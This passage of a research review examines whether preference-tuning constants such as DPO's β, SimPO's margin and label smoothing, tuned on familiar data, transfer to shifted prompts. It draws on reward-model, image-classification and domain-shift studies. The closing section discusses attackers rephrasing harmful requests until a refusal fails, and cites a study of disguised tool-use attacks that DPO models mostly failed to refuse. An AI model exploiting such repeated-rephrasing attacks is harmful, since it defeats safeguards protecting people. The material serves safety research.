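| Baseline, 8B | Standard | 66.8 → 67.9 | 80.0 → 80.7 |
| Baseline, 3B | Standard | 65.3 → 66.2 | 78.8 → 79.0 |
| Baseline, 3B | Label-token | 65.3 → 66.7 | 78.8 → 80.2 |
| GRAM, 3B | Label-token | 68.4 → 70.6 | 82.1 → 83.6 |

Smoothing raised both scores every time. On HHH-Alignment, standard smoothing lowered the 8B baseline's accuracy by 0.8 points but raised the 3B baseline's by 0.9. It also seemed to help a policy trained against the 8B baseline, raising the policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 5.8% to 7.9%.

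GRAM's sweep of ε comes closer to testing whether tuning overfits. Accuracy on RewardBench, the unfamiliar test, peaked at 85.1% at ε = 0.1 and was lower at 0.01. On familiar pairs, the paper describes accuracy as rising until ε = 0.1, but it also reports a peak of 71.9% at around 0.01, compared with 70.4% at 0.1 in the main results. If the reported peak is correct, tuning on familiar pairs would have chosen an ε too small for unfamiliar ones. But the familiar test has only 1,000 pairs, so a difference of 1.5 points could easily be chance.

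Changing the type of reward model produced a much clearer reversal. An ordinary 8B reward model scored 69.3% on familiar pairs and 74.1% on RewardBench, while the generative baseline scored 66.8% and 80.0%. The 3B models showed the same pattern.

### From machine labels to human labels

In *CMI-RewardBench*, Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for generated music on 110,000 pairs labelled by another model, then fine-tuned it on human preferences. Before fine-tuning, the model trained without label smoothing ranked about 71% of the human-labelled test pairs correctly, but its average loss on them could exceed 1.2, compared with 0.69 for random guessing.

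High loss with decent accuracy is a sign of overconfidence. A model that is right 71% of the time but always 99% confident has a loss of 1.34. Capping its confidence at 90% cuts the loss to 0.74 without changing any rankings. The loss on machine-labelled validation pairs stayed stable, so monitoring it would not have revealed the problem.

Ma, Xia and colleagues then smoothed the machine labels to 0.9 and 0.1, equivalent to ε = 0.1 in the loss above. (They call this ε = 0.2 because they define the constant differently.) The table shows accuracy on 500 human-labelled pairs after fine-tuning:

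| First stage | Musical quality | Match to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 69.3 |
| Machine labels | 75.2 | 71.0 |
| Smoothed machine labels | 77.8 | 74.0 |

Smoothing raised accuracy by 2.6 and 3.0 points on the two criteria, or 13 and 15 more pairs judged correctly. The two gains aren't independent, because annotators preferred the same clip on both criteria about 82% of the time. The runs with smoothing also had a shorter first stage, which may have contributed to the gains, although accuracy with smoothing varied by only about a point between 2,000 and 20,000 steps.

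Smoothing didn't help on every test. In a version trained on labels from two different models, smoothing raised accuracy on the human-labelled pairs from 76.8% to 77.5% and on Music Arena, a separate set of user preferences, from 69.9% to 70.7%. But it lowered the correlation with human ratings of clips in a third dataset, PAM, from 0.55 to 0.45.

### Are the differences larger than sampling error?

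When two models rank the same test pairs, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is √(d/n), where n is the number of pairs and d is the share that exactly one model ranks correctly. If d is 15%, the standard error is 0.4 percentage points for 8,000 pairs, 0.7 for 3,000, 1.2 for 1,000, 1.7 for 500 and 2.6 for 221. These figures do not include variation between training runs.

| Change to the loss | Familiar pairs | Unfamiliar pairs |
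|---|---|---|
| Margin from GPT-4 ratings, HH-RLHF | +0.9 | Not tested |
| Margin, Gemma, 400,000 pairs | −0.1 | +1.4 to +2.0 |
| Margin, Gemma, 40,000 pairs | +0.8 | −0.5 to +1.9 |
| Smoothing, Gemma, 400,000 pairs | −0.6 | −1.3 to +2.4 |
| Smoothing, Gemma, 40,000 pairs | −0.3 | −3.4 to +2.8 |
| Standard smoothing, generative baseline, 8B | +1.1 | −0.8 to +0.7 |
| Standard smoothing, generative baseline, 3B | +0.9 | +0.2 to +0.9 |
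| Label-token smoothing, GRAM, 3B | +2.2 | +1.5 |

The benefits of margins and label smoothing were not reliably limited to familiar pairs. Margins usually helped on familiar pairs and also helped Gemma on most unfamiliar tests, but they lowered Mistral's RewardBench average. Smoothing helped on both kinds of data most consistently in generative reward models, though even the largest gains there were only about two standard errors. In Gemma, smoothing slightly lowered accuracy on familiar pairs and had mixed effects on unfamiliar tests.

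Most of these experiments compare a loss with and without a constant, so they provide little evidence about whether tuning the constant's value overfits. *GRAM*'s sweep of ε is the exception, and it would be easy to make more precise. Testing the same models on all 8,000 held-out Unified-Feedback pairs instead of 1,000 would reduce the standard error on familiar data from about 1.2 points to 0.4.

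## Why can a loss that fits its own task better transfer worse?

Few experiments with preference losses test several values of a hyperparameter on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. Such experiments are more common in image classification, the field that inspired SimPO's target margin. In the closest parallel, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues found that networks trained with losses that gave higher accuracy on the original task tended to be less useful for other tasks (*Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, 2020).

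### Nine losses on ImageNet

Kornblith and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, to sort ImageNet photos into 1,000 classes. They compared softmax cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, with eight alternatives. They tuned each loss on held-out ImageNet photos and trained eight networks per loss.

To measure transfer, they froze each network and used the output of its penultimate layer, a list of numbers called features, as a fixed description of each image. They then trained a linear classifier on those features for each of eight other datasets, which cover food, birds, scenes, cars, pets, flowers and two collections of small images of everyday objects. The table shows three of the eight datasets and lists the losses in order of class separation, which is explained below.

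| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Food | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.35 | 74.6 | 60.3 | 92.0 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.42 | 72.7 | 54.8 | 92.9 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9 | 0.43 | 73.4 | 56.1 | 92.5 |
| Dropout | 77.5 | 0.46 | 72.6 | 54.7 | 92.6 |
| Logit normalization | 77.8 | 0.52 | 66.3 | 45.4 | 92.0 |
| Extra final-layer penalty | 77.7 | 0.57 | 70.6 | 50.3 | 92.4 |
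| Logit penalty | 77.7 | 0.60 | 68.1 | 48.3 | 92.3 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.64 | 62.0 | 36.7 | 91.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.85 | 39.8 | 15.3 | 84.7 |

Every alternative except squared error significantly beat ordinary softmax on ImageNet, yet softmax features transferred best to most of the other datasets. Compared with softmax, cosine softmax scored 0.9 points higher on ImageNet but 23.6 points lower on cars. ImageNet accuracy alone doesn't predict how much worse a loss's features transfer, since sigmoid cross-entropy matched cosine softmax on ImageNet but scored 19 points higher on cars.

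### What class separation measures

Class separation predicts transfer much better. It compares how far apart two images of the same class are, on average, with how far apart any two images are:

class separation = 1 − (average distance within a class) / (average distance overall)

Distance here is one minus the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors. Class separation is 0.5 if images of the same class are on average half as far apart as images in general, and 1 if images of the same class have identical features. Across the nine losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average transfer accuracy was −0.93.

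The proposed mechanism is that a loss can increase the separation between classes by discarding variation within each class. ImageNet has a single class for sports cars, so a network can give every sports car the same features without doing worse on ImageNet. A classifier using those features would then have little information for telling 196 models of car apart. This would explain why accuracy on cars fell so far.

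Networks with slightly more class separation did slightly better on Pets, an exception that makes sense because 25 of the dataset's 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes. Kornblith and colleagues also retrained the final layer on ImageNet's classes using only 40,000 images, and the features with more separation did substantially better. They concluded that these features are overfit to the training classes, not to the training images.

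### The temperature result

Cosine softmax has a temperature, τ, that divides the similarity between an image and a class. SimPO and DPO multiply by β, so a low τ corresponds to a high β. Training with different temperatures changed separation within a single loss:

| τ | 1/τ | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Food | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 74.9 | 0.24 | 73.4 | 62.9 | 91.7 |
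| 0.02 | 50 | 77.0 | 0.36 | 72.1 | 58.5 | 92.2 |
| 0.04 | 25 | 77.6 | 0.56 | 66.0 | 45.1 | 91.7 |
| 0.06 | 17 | 77.5 | 0.69 | 60.3 | 33.3 | 91.0 |
| 0.08 | 12.5 | 77.6 | 0.77 | 53.7 | 25.7 | 89.3 |

The lowest temperature scored 2.7 points below the best on ImageNet but gave the best features for seven of the eight transfer datasets. This is close to the reversal in rankings that a trade-off in preference tuning would require, but the transfer test differs because it trains a new final layer.

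As τ rose from 0.04 to 0.08, ImageNet accuracy barely changed, while accuracy on cars fell by 19 points. A developer who tuned τ on ImageNet might therefore choose any of these settings.

A high τ forces classes apart because the network has to align each image more closely with its class to reach the same confidence. Suppose an image has zero similarity to the 999 wrong classes. To give the right class a probability of 96%, the image's similarity to that class, divided by τ, must be about 10. That requires a cosine similarity of 0.1 at τ = 0.01, but 0.8 at τ = 0.08.

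In SimPO, a low β or a large γ similarly requires a wider gap in log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses before the loss gets close to zero. If the parallel holds, both should hurt transfer. However, a cosine can't exceed 1, while the log-probability gap can keep growing.

The temperature result is also unlikely to be a learning-rate effect. Kornblith and colleagues multiplied the loss by τ to reduce the temperature's influence on gradient size, which is the same correction as Kruzhilov's division by β. For temperatures of 0.05 and above, the pattern was the same without this correction.

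Unlike the work discussed above, *CLOSER* (2024) tested explicit margins. It used networks that learn a set of base classes and later add new ones from a few examples. Temperature affected performance more than the margin did, and the best overall accuracy came at τ = 1/32 with no margin. Lower temperatures spread the features out, which helped with new classes.

### New tasks and new inputs

For preference training, it matters whether the task itself changes or only the inputs do. Kornblith and colleagues tested the same networks on five shifted versions of ImageNet, including sketches, artistic renditions and corrupted photos. The classes were still ImageNet's, and the alternative losses beat ordinary softmax in almost every case. The differences between losses were also much smaller. Accuracy on sketches ranged from 21.8% to 24.8% across the nine losses, compared with 15.3% to 60.3% on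 cars.

The trade-off therefore appeared when the networks had to draw new distinctions, and mostly disappeared when they had to draw familiar distinctions on unusual images. By analogy, a preference loss that separates chosen from rejected responses too sharply might still work well on unfamiliar prompts, as long as the same qualities make a response good. The risk of poor transfer would be greater where a good response depends on a distinction that the training labels didn't capture.

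Fine-tuning the whole network on each new dataset also removed most of the differences between the losses. Average accuracy ranged only from 85.1% to 86.4%, and much of that gap came from one dataset of scenes. The losses had mainly changed the last few layers, which fine-tuning rewrites.

### Does collapse always hurt transfer?

Later work studies neural collapse, an extreme form of class separation in which all the features of a class shrink to a single point and the points for different classes spread as far apart as possible. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, compared the layers of an image network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Layers with stronger collapse transferred worse to new classes (a correlation of −0.60) but were better at detecting images that belonged to no known class (a correlation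 of 0.77).

An intermediate amount of separation may transfer best. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports the best average transfer with moderate variation within classes. Features with no variation within classes did worst on a new set of 100 classes.

*Neural Collapse by Design* (Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports the main contrary result. Its two losses, which like cosine softmax compare images and classes by angle alone, scored at least 95% on measures of collapse, beat ordinary cross-entropy on accuracy, and improved transfer by an average of 5.5% in relative terms. If nearly collapsed features can transfer this well, class separation can't fully explain poor transfer, even though it tracked transfer closely across Kornblith and colleagues' nine losses.

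### Do familiar and shifted accuracy rise together?

Most evidence is more reassuring when the inputs shift but the classes stay the same. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. After a transformation that stretches both ends of the scale, the points often fell close to a rising line. The line explained 99.6% of the variation when the shifted data was a newly collected copy of ImageNet's test set, and 98.4% when it was satellite images from later years.

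Changing hyperparameters such as model size and regularization moved models along the line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution performance. If preference losses behaved the same way, the setting that did best on familiar prompts would usually do best on shifted ones too.

But a tight linear fit across thousands of models is less useful for comparing two similar settings. Suppose accuracy on shifted data has a standard deviation of 10 points across models. A line that explains 99% of the variance still leaves a typical scatter of 1 point, since √0.01 × 10 = 1. Two values of β whose accuracies differ by half a point on familiar data could easily rank in the opposite order on shifted data.

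Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. The clearest was Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides in which the shifted images come from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) retrained only the last layer of ten pretrained networks on Camelyon17, for between 1 and 10 epochs. Within nearly every network, accuracy on familiar hospitals and accuracy on the new hospital moved in opposite directions as the number of epochs changed. The pattern disappeared when they pooled the networks and kept only the models trained for 10 epochs. They also found inverse relationships, to varying extents, in four of five other datasets.

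Teney and colleagues attribute this to features that predict the label in the training data but are misleading elsewhere. Suppose one feature predicts the label correctly 85% of the time everywhere, and another does so 95% of the time in training but 30% of the time on new data. Relying on the second feature instead of the first raises accuracy on data like the training set by 10 points and lowers accuracy on new data by 55. Such features are more common when the shift is large, so Teney and colleagues expect the two accuracies to rise together under mild shifts and to move in opposite directions only under more severe ones.

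They also criticize keeping only the models that score best on in-distribution data, because this discards the models that could reveal a trade-off. Published preference-tuning results often have this problem, since they report out-of-distribution benchmarks only for the chosen hyperparameters.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that label noise combined with irrelevant features can also make the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negative. This is a particular concern for preference data, whose labels are often noisy.

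Recent work suggests that benchmarks and averages hide some of these failures. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data rise together partly because popular benchmarks lack the shifts that would make misleading features harmful. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched shifted test sets for groups of examples on which models with higher familiar accuracy did worse. In a set of chest X-rays, the correlation between familiar and shifted accuracy was 0.86 overall but −0.60 on a subset with about three-quarters of the images. In a dataset of toxic and harmless comments, about half of the shifted examples formed a subset with a negative correlation.

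The search chose these subsets to make the correlation as low as possible, so a developer wouldn't necessarily encounter them as a group in practice. But the negative correlations also held for models not used in the search, and random subsets kept the positive correlation, so the chosen subsets aren't just flukes of the search.

A language model's results on one out-of-distribution test set may not carry over to another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo2 and OPT models and tracked their performance on several such test sets. After controlling for in-distribution performance, they found that scores on any two of these sets could be positively or negatively correlated, depending on the model.

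### How far the parallel reaches

Kornblith and colleagues trained their networks from random weights for well over 100 epochs. Preference training starts from a pretrained model, often lasts a single epoch and usually changes the model only slightly, so it may never come near neural collapse. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of neural collapse after training of ordinary length in ResNet-50 on images or in BERT, an older language model, on text.

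Preference pairs also lack fixed classes. The same response can be chosen in one pair and rejected in another, so there is no single point that all chosen responses should shrink to. And a chatbot's users read the text it generates rather than training a new classifier on its features.

A wide target lead might still cause a similar loss of detail. If a dataset's labels mostly reward polite, well-organized answers, the model might learn to separate these from rude or messy ones while neglecting the difference between correct and incorrect polite answers. SimPO's maths results lend this hypothesis little support, since the model with the largest target lead wasn't among those whose maths scores fell the most.

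## How do different settings fare when the test prompts come from elsewhere?

A search found no study that tests the trade-off directly by sweeping β, γ or ε in models that write responses and scoring them on both familiar and shifted prompts. The closest experiments test separate reward models.

In theory, a tighter setting should help on unfamiliar prompts because the learned reward is more likely to be wrong there. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) makes the same argument for the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. The published experiments either vary the constants but test only on shifted prompts, or test on both familiar and shifted prompts but keep the constants fixed.

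### A large sweep, scored only under shift

Ahrabian and colleagues used about 86,000 GPU hours to test different hyperparameter values under distribution shift. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on preference pairs from SafeRLHF and tested it on prompts from HH-RLHF. Both datasets concern helpfulness and safety but draw their texts from different sources. A reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored the responses.

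The experiments tested 24 combinations of β and γ for SimPO, five values of β for DPO and six for length-normalized DPO (LN-DPO), each with several learning rates and either one or three epochs of training.

LN-DPO is the DPO loss with each log-ratio divided by the length of the response:

LN-DPO loss = −log σ( (β / |y⁺|) log[ π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ] − (β / |y⁻|) log[ π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

Dividing by length matters because DPO's log-ratios vary more for long responses. For example, if the chosen response's log-ratio exceeds the rejected one's by 0.1 per token, DPO with β = 0.1 gives a reward gap of 0.5 (62% confidence) for a pair of 50-token responses and 4 (98% confidence) for a pair of 400-token responses. LN-DPO with β = 2 gives a gap of 0.2 for both pairs.

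LN-DPO also differs from SimPO in how it treats pairs that the starting model ranks against the label. If the rejected response starts with a lead of 0.5 per token, SimPO with β = 2 and γ = 1 gives the pair a weight of σ(2), or 0.88. LN-DPO gives it 0.5, like every other pair. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that this could make LN-DPO less sensitive to wrong labels, but they didn't test this.

At their best settings, the three methods scored similarly. The paper reports LN-DPO and SimPO as percentage changes from DPO, converted here to absolute values:

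| Best setting of each method | DPO | LN-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the dataset's chosen responses | 77.1% | 77.7% | 79.5% |
| Win rate against the starting model | 60.7% | 62.0% | 63.7% |
| Mean response length, in tokens | 120 | 101 | 92 |
| KL from the starting model | 55.0 | 40.7 | 43.6 |

These peak scores are somewhat inflated, because Ahrabian and colleagues chose both the starting checkpoint and each method's best setting using the same test set on which they report results. SimPO probably benefited most, since it had the largest hyperparameter grid.

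DPO won 47.5% of direct comparisons with SimPO when each method was at its best setting, and 44.3% when each was at the 75th percentile of its own runs. Ahrabian and colleagues call this a sharp drop, though it is only about three percentage points. SimPO and LN-DPO also scored higher than DPO on average over the whole grid, so a developer who can do only a few runs is more likely to get a good model from either of them.

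Many of the DPO runs failed to improve on the starting model. A large β or a low learning rate could have kept these models close to their starting point. Kruzhilov showed that a very small β can also stall training, but that is an unlikely explanation here because lower values of β did better on average.

The settings that worked best under this shift were fairly loose. For DPO, lower values of β scored higher but varied more between runs, and Ahrabian and colleagues considered 0.05 the best compromise. For SimPO, they recommend a β of 1.0 or 1.5 with a γ of about 1.2. These values give a target lead of 0.8 to 1.2 per token, at or above the largest that Meng and colleagues chose for any of their models. This sweep is therefore evidence against a general rule that unfamiliar prompts call for a tight β and a small margin.

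But the sweep can't show whether there is a trade-off, because the paper has no scores on held-out SafeRLHF prompts. The same loose settings might have been best there, or even looser ones. The shift was also mild, since a model that learns to be helpful and harmless on one dataset has learned most of what it needs to do well on the other.

### The best β changed with the training data

*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) reports a smaller sweep of β in DPO, using two training sets and two chat benchmarks. The scores below are from Arena-Hard at each setting's best epoch, with confidence intervals of roughly two points either way.

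| Model | Training pairs | β = 0.02 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Magpie-G27 | 25.4 | 27.0 | 27.7 | 30.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Magpie-G27 | 32.1 | 40.1 | 38.4 | 40.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Magpie-Pro | 36.7 | 34.5 | 33.8 | 34.0 |

On Arena-Hard, a β of 0.02 was the worst setting for Gemma-2-9B with one training set and the best with the other. WildBench gave the same result, although its differences were small compared with its confidence intervals. The benchmarks differed on Magpie-G27, where 0.2 scored highest on Arena-Hard for both models, but the best value on WildBench was 0.05 for Mistral and 0.1 for Gemma. Neither benchmark comes from the training data, so the sweep has no in-distribution score for comparison. It does show that the best β on a shifted benchmark can be low or high, depending on the training pairs.

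### Five objectives across three shifts

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, did score their models on both familiar and shifted prompts, but they varied the training method and the data instead of the constants. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B with supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example responses, and then with one of five objectives:

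- DPO.
- KTO, which learns from single responses labelled good or bad.
- ORPO, which adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning and needs no reference model.
- PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this purpose.
- GRPO, a newer algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt.

In one test, models trained on summarizing Reddit posts were tested on summarizing news articles. In another, models trained on questions from an engineering forum were tested on questions from a cooking forum. In the last, models trained on requests about cybercrime were tested on requests about violence and physical harm.

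The paper's appendix lists a single value for each constant, including a β of 0.1 for both DPO and KTO, and mentions no hyperparameter search. DPO used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and KTO used 8 × 10⁻⁷, so part of any difference between their results could come from the learning rate.

The summarization results varied most. The table shows how often a GPT-5-nano judge preferred Llama's summary to the human reference summary:

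| Supervised stage | Preference stage | Reddit (familiar) | News (shifted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Reddit | None | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| Reddit and news | None | 61.6 | 57.3 |
| Reddit | DPO, Reddit | 89.9 | 58.1 |
| Reddit | KTO, Reddit | 81.1 | 51.1 |
| Reddit | PPO, Reddit | 44.3 | 59.7 |
| Reddit | GRPO, Reddit | 62.6 | 58.8 |
| Reddit and news | DPO, Reddit | 87.7 | 68.5 |
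| Machine-written news summaries | None | 95.7 | 83.4 |
| Machine-written news summaries | DPO, machine-labelled news | 95.8 | 78.5 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that methods trained on a fixed set of pairs, such as DPO, are "highly brittle" under shift. They point to the gap between the Reddit and news scores, which is 31.8 points for DPO and 3.8 for GRPO. But the two methods score within a point of each other on news, and GRPO's gap is smaller because its Reddit score is 27 points lower than DPO's. The untrained Llama model already had a gap of 29 points, so most of DPO's gap was there before training.

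Compared with supervised fine-tuning on Reddit alone, DPO raised the score by 30 points on Reddit and 22 on news. The clearest sign of a trade-off is PPO, which scored far below DPO on Reddit but 1.6 points above it on news. However, Karouzos and colleagues attribute this pattern partly to unstable training that made the model forget what it had learned about Reddit.

In an earlier study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) also found that preference training helped on both familiar and shifted inputs. Reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning on both, and its advantage grew with the size of the shift. They tested the same shift from Reddit to news, as well as shifts between sets of instructions. The researchers fixed the weight of the KL penalty at 0.05 after early experiments, so this study doesn't compare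 different hyperparameter settings either.

Methods that learn from fixed data don't all do badly under shift. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) trained LLaMA-7B on a mixture of instructions and safety data. DPO and KTO gave the most factually reliable answers on shifted instructions, and DPO and PPO did best on safety. ORPO's safety score dropped sharply on shifted prompts.

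### Data from the new domain helped most

Adding news to the supervised stage raised Llama's news score by 21 points without preference training and by 10 points with DPO. Machine-labelled news pairs helped even more. To make them, Karouzos and colleagues had a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, summarize each article, then labelled its summary as chosen and the original human one as rejected.

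About 5 of the 20 points of improvement came from the larger model's better writing, and the rest came from the news articles. DPO trained on machine-labelled pairs made the same way from Reddit posts scored 62.9 on news, compared with 58.1 for the original Reddit pairs and 78.5 for the machine-labelled news pairs. With only a tenth of the machine-labelled news data, it still scored 77.1.

With this method, many of the summaries began to follow one template, opening with "The article discusses" whatever the subject. About 10% fitted the full template, compared with 0.2% of the human summaries. The judge's scores did not reflect this problem, so the high win rates overstate how well the model had learned to summarize news.

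The judge also affected the cooking results. Most scores on cooking questions were close to those on engineering questions, which suggests that the shift hardly mattered. But when Karouzos and colleagues told the judge to penalize engineering jargon in cooking advice, the win rate of DPO trained only on engineering questions fell from 61.5% to 57.6%, while that of DPO trained on machine-labelled cooking answers rose from 75.5% to 79.0%.

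In the safety test, data from the new domain again made a large difference. After GRPO with a reward model trained on cybercrime pairs, only 39.5% of Llama's responses to violent requests passed OpenAI's moderation system unflagged. With a reward model trained on machine-labelled pairs about violence, 95.6% did. But the choice of objective could undo such a gain. OLMo scored 95.6% after supervised training on machine-written responses about violence, but only 63.1% after DPO on pairs of the same kind. KTO and ORPO kept its score above 95%.

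### DPO's implicit reward under shift

A DPO-trained model can also use its implicit reward to rank responses that other models wrote. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared this ranking with that of a separate reward model trained on the same pairs. They trained on one dataset at a time and tested on held-out pairs from it and on five other datasets:

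| Model | Training pairs | Familiar: DPO | Familiar: separate | Shifted: DPO | Shifted: separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Chatbot Arena | 74.6 | 75.3 | 59.2 | 62.2 |
| Gemma-2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8 | 70.8 | 59.7 | 64.1 |
| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 74.8 | 77.5 | 62.0 | 65.6 |
| Gemma-7B | Chatbot Arena | 81.2 | 79.1 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-7B | HH-RLHF | 75.3 | 71.7 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
| Gemma-7B | UltraFeedback | 79.9 | 82.5 | 67.7 | 69.0 |
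| Mistral-7B | Chatbot Arena | 81.1 | 78.8 | 62.6 | 64.6 |
| Mistral-7B | HH-RLHF | 70.7 | 72.3 | 63.2 | 68.1 |
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 81.7 | 81.6 | 66.4 | 69.2 |

DPO and the separate reward model were equally accurate on average on familiar pairs, but the separate reward model was more accurate in all nine comparisons on shifted pairs, by an average of 2.8 points. In three rows, DPO led by at least two points on familiar pairs and trailed on shifted ones. A trade-off in the constants would produce this kind of reversal, but here it comes from how the model computes the reward.

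Lin and colleagues also came close to running a paired sweep of β. They searched over three values of β, three learning rates and three training lengths, and kept the combination with the highest accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, which had β = 0.03. Among the 12 combinations they report for Gemma-7B, accuracy ranged from 78.1% to 80.5%. Raising β from 0.03 to 0.1 with the other settings fixed changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points, in no consistent direction. They report scores on the five shifted datasets only for the winning combination. Scoring the other trained models on those datasets would have completed the sweep, at least for ranking.

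The implicit reward's weaker ranking also reduced the gains from later training. In two rounds of online DPO, Gemma-2B's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with labels from the separate reward model, but only to 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward.

### Why the implicit reward generalizes differently

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, attribute the difference to implicit rewards depending more on the specific words in a response. A separate reward model scores an internal vector that summarizes the whole response, and responses with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors. An implicit reward is computed from the probabilities of individual tokens. Training that makes "Yes, I agree" more probable can make "Certainly, that's right" less probable, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must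 sum to one.

Razin and colleagues tested separate and implicit reward models with statements that a model could agree or disagree with. Both kinds learned to rank hand-written agreement above disagreement. On paraphrased responses, the separate reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit ones got only about 2% right, far worse than guessing.

Tests on ordinary datasets were less extreme, and they show that the type of shift matters:

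| Training pairs | Test pairs | Separate | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Familiar | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Familiar | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit reward did worse when familiar content was reworded, but it did 10 points better when trained on general chat and tested on maths and code. So Lin and colleagues' finding that it generalizes worse doesn't hold for every shift. Razin and colleagues leave open why it sometimes does better.

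They also ruled out a popular alternative explanation, that an implicit reward model has a harder task because it must learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. They trained models to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit reward model ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly but couldn't write a single correct route.

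β has little power over this weakness, at least in theory. In Razin and colleagues' analysis of a single training step, β changes how far the implicit reward of another response moves, but not whether it goes up or down. They also prove a stronger result for a simplified case, in which responses are one token long and the internal vectors stay fixed. There, an implicit reward model ranks responses made of unseen tokens no better than chance, whatever the value of β. Leaving out the reference model didn't remove the weakness in their experiments, so SimPO's reward probably shares it.

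### Which choices matter most?

The experiments use different benchmarks, so a point in one isn't strictly equal to a point in another. Their sizes still give a rough order:

| Choice | Comparison | Difference on the shifted test, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Machine-labelled news instead of Reddit, DPO | 20.4 |
| Data | News added to the supervised stage before DPO | 10.4 |
| Starting model | Gemma-2-9B or Mistral-7B, each at its best β | 10.8 |
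| Starting model | Llama or OLMo, after mixed supervised training and DPO | 1.6 |
| Objective | Best and worst of DPO, KTO, PPO and GRPO on news | 8.6 |
| Objective | SimPO or DPO, each at its best setting | 2.4 |
| Constants | β from 0.02 to 0.2, Gemma on Magpie-G27 | 8.7 |
| Constants | β from 0.02 to 0.2, Mistral on Magpie-G27 | 4.6 |
| Constants | β from 0.02 to 0.2, Gemma on Magpie-Pro | 2.9 |

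Data from the new domain had the largest effect. The starting model probably had the second largest, but its effect depended on later training. Before any training, OLMo's win rate on news was 23 points higher than Llama's. After both were trained on Reddit and news and then with DPO, Llama's was slightly higher.

The evidence doesn't show that the choice of objective matters more than the constants. Their effects overlap, and most comparisons of objectives tested each one at a single untuned setting. β values below those in the table can also be harmful. In *GAW-PO*'s sweep, DPO's average benchmark score fell sharply once β dropped below about 0.02.

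The choice of β also interacts with the choice of data, so a poorly chosen β can hide the benefit of better data. Gemma-2-9B scored 36.7 on Arena-Hard with Magpie-Pro and the best β for that dataset, 0.02. Switching to Magpie-G27 at the same β lowered the score to 32.1, which might lead a developer to reject the new data. Raising β to 0.2 brought the Magpie-G27 score up to 40.8.

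## What does this mean for refusals and other behaviour that must hold on new inputs?

Win rate is an average over prompts, which is usually good enough for ordinary chat. If a new β lowers it from 60% to 59%, users occasionally get a slightly worse answer. Refusals of harmful requests need a stricter standard, because a single failure can do serious harm and some people search for failures on purpose. A fall of 0.9 percentage points in the refusal rate, from 99.9% to 99%, means ten times as many failures. If each rephrasing of a request has an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tries 100 has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with about 10% if each has a 0.1% chance.

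Factual reliability poses a similar problem. *The Alignment Paradox* found extra confident errors at low β on only 0.5% of questions, which would barely change an average score.

### How an average hides failures

*MCP Safety Training* (2025) studies models that use software tools and receive harmful requests disguised as harmless ones. After DPO, the average refusal rate was 3.83 times the "strict" rate, which presumably counts a request as refused only if the model refuses on every attempt. The rate based on a majority vote over attempts was 2.7 times the strict rate. By the strict measure, the best DPO model still failed to refuse two-thirds of the test attacks.

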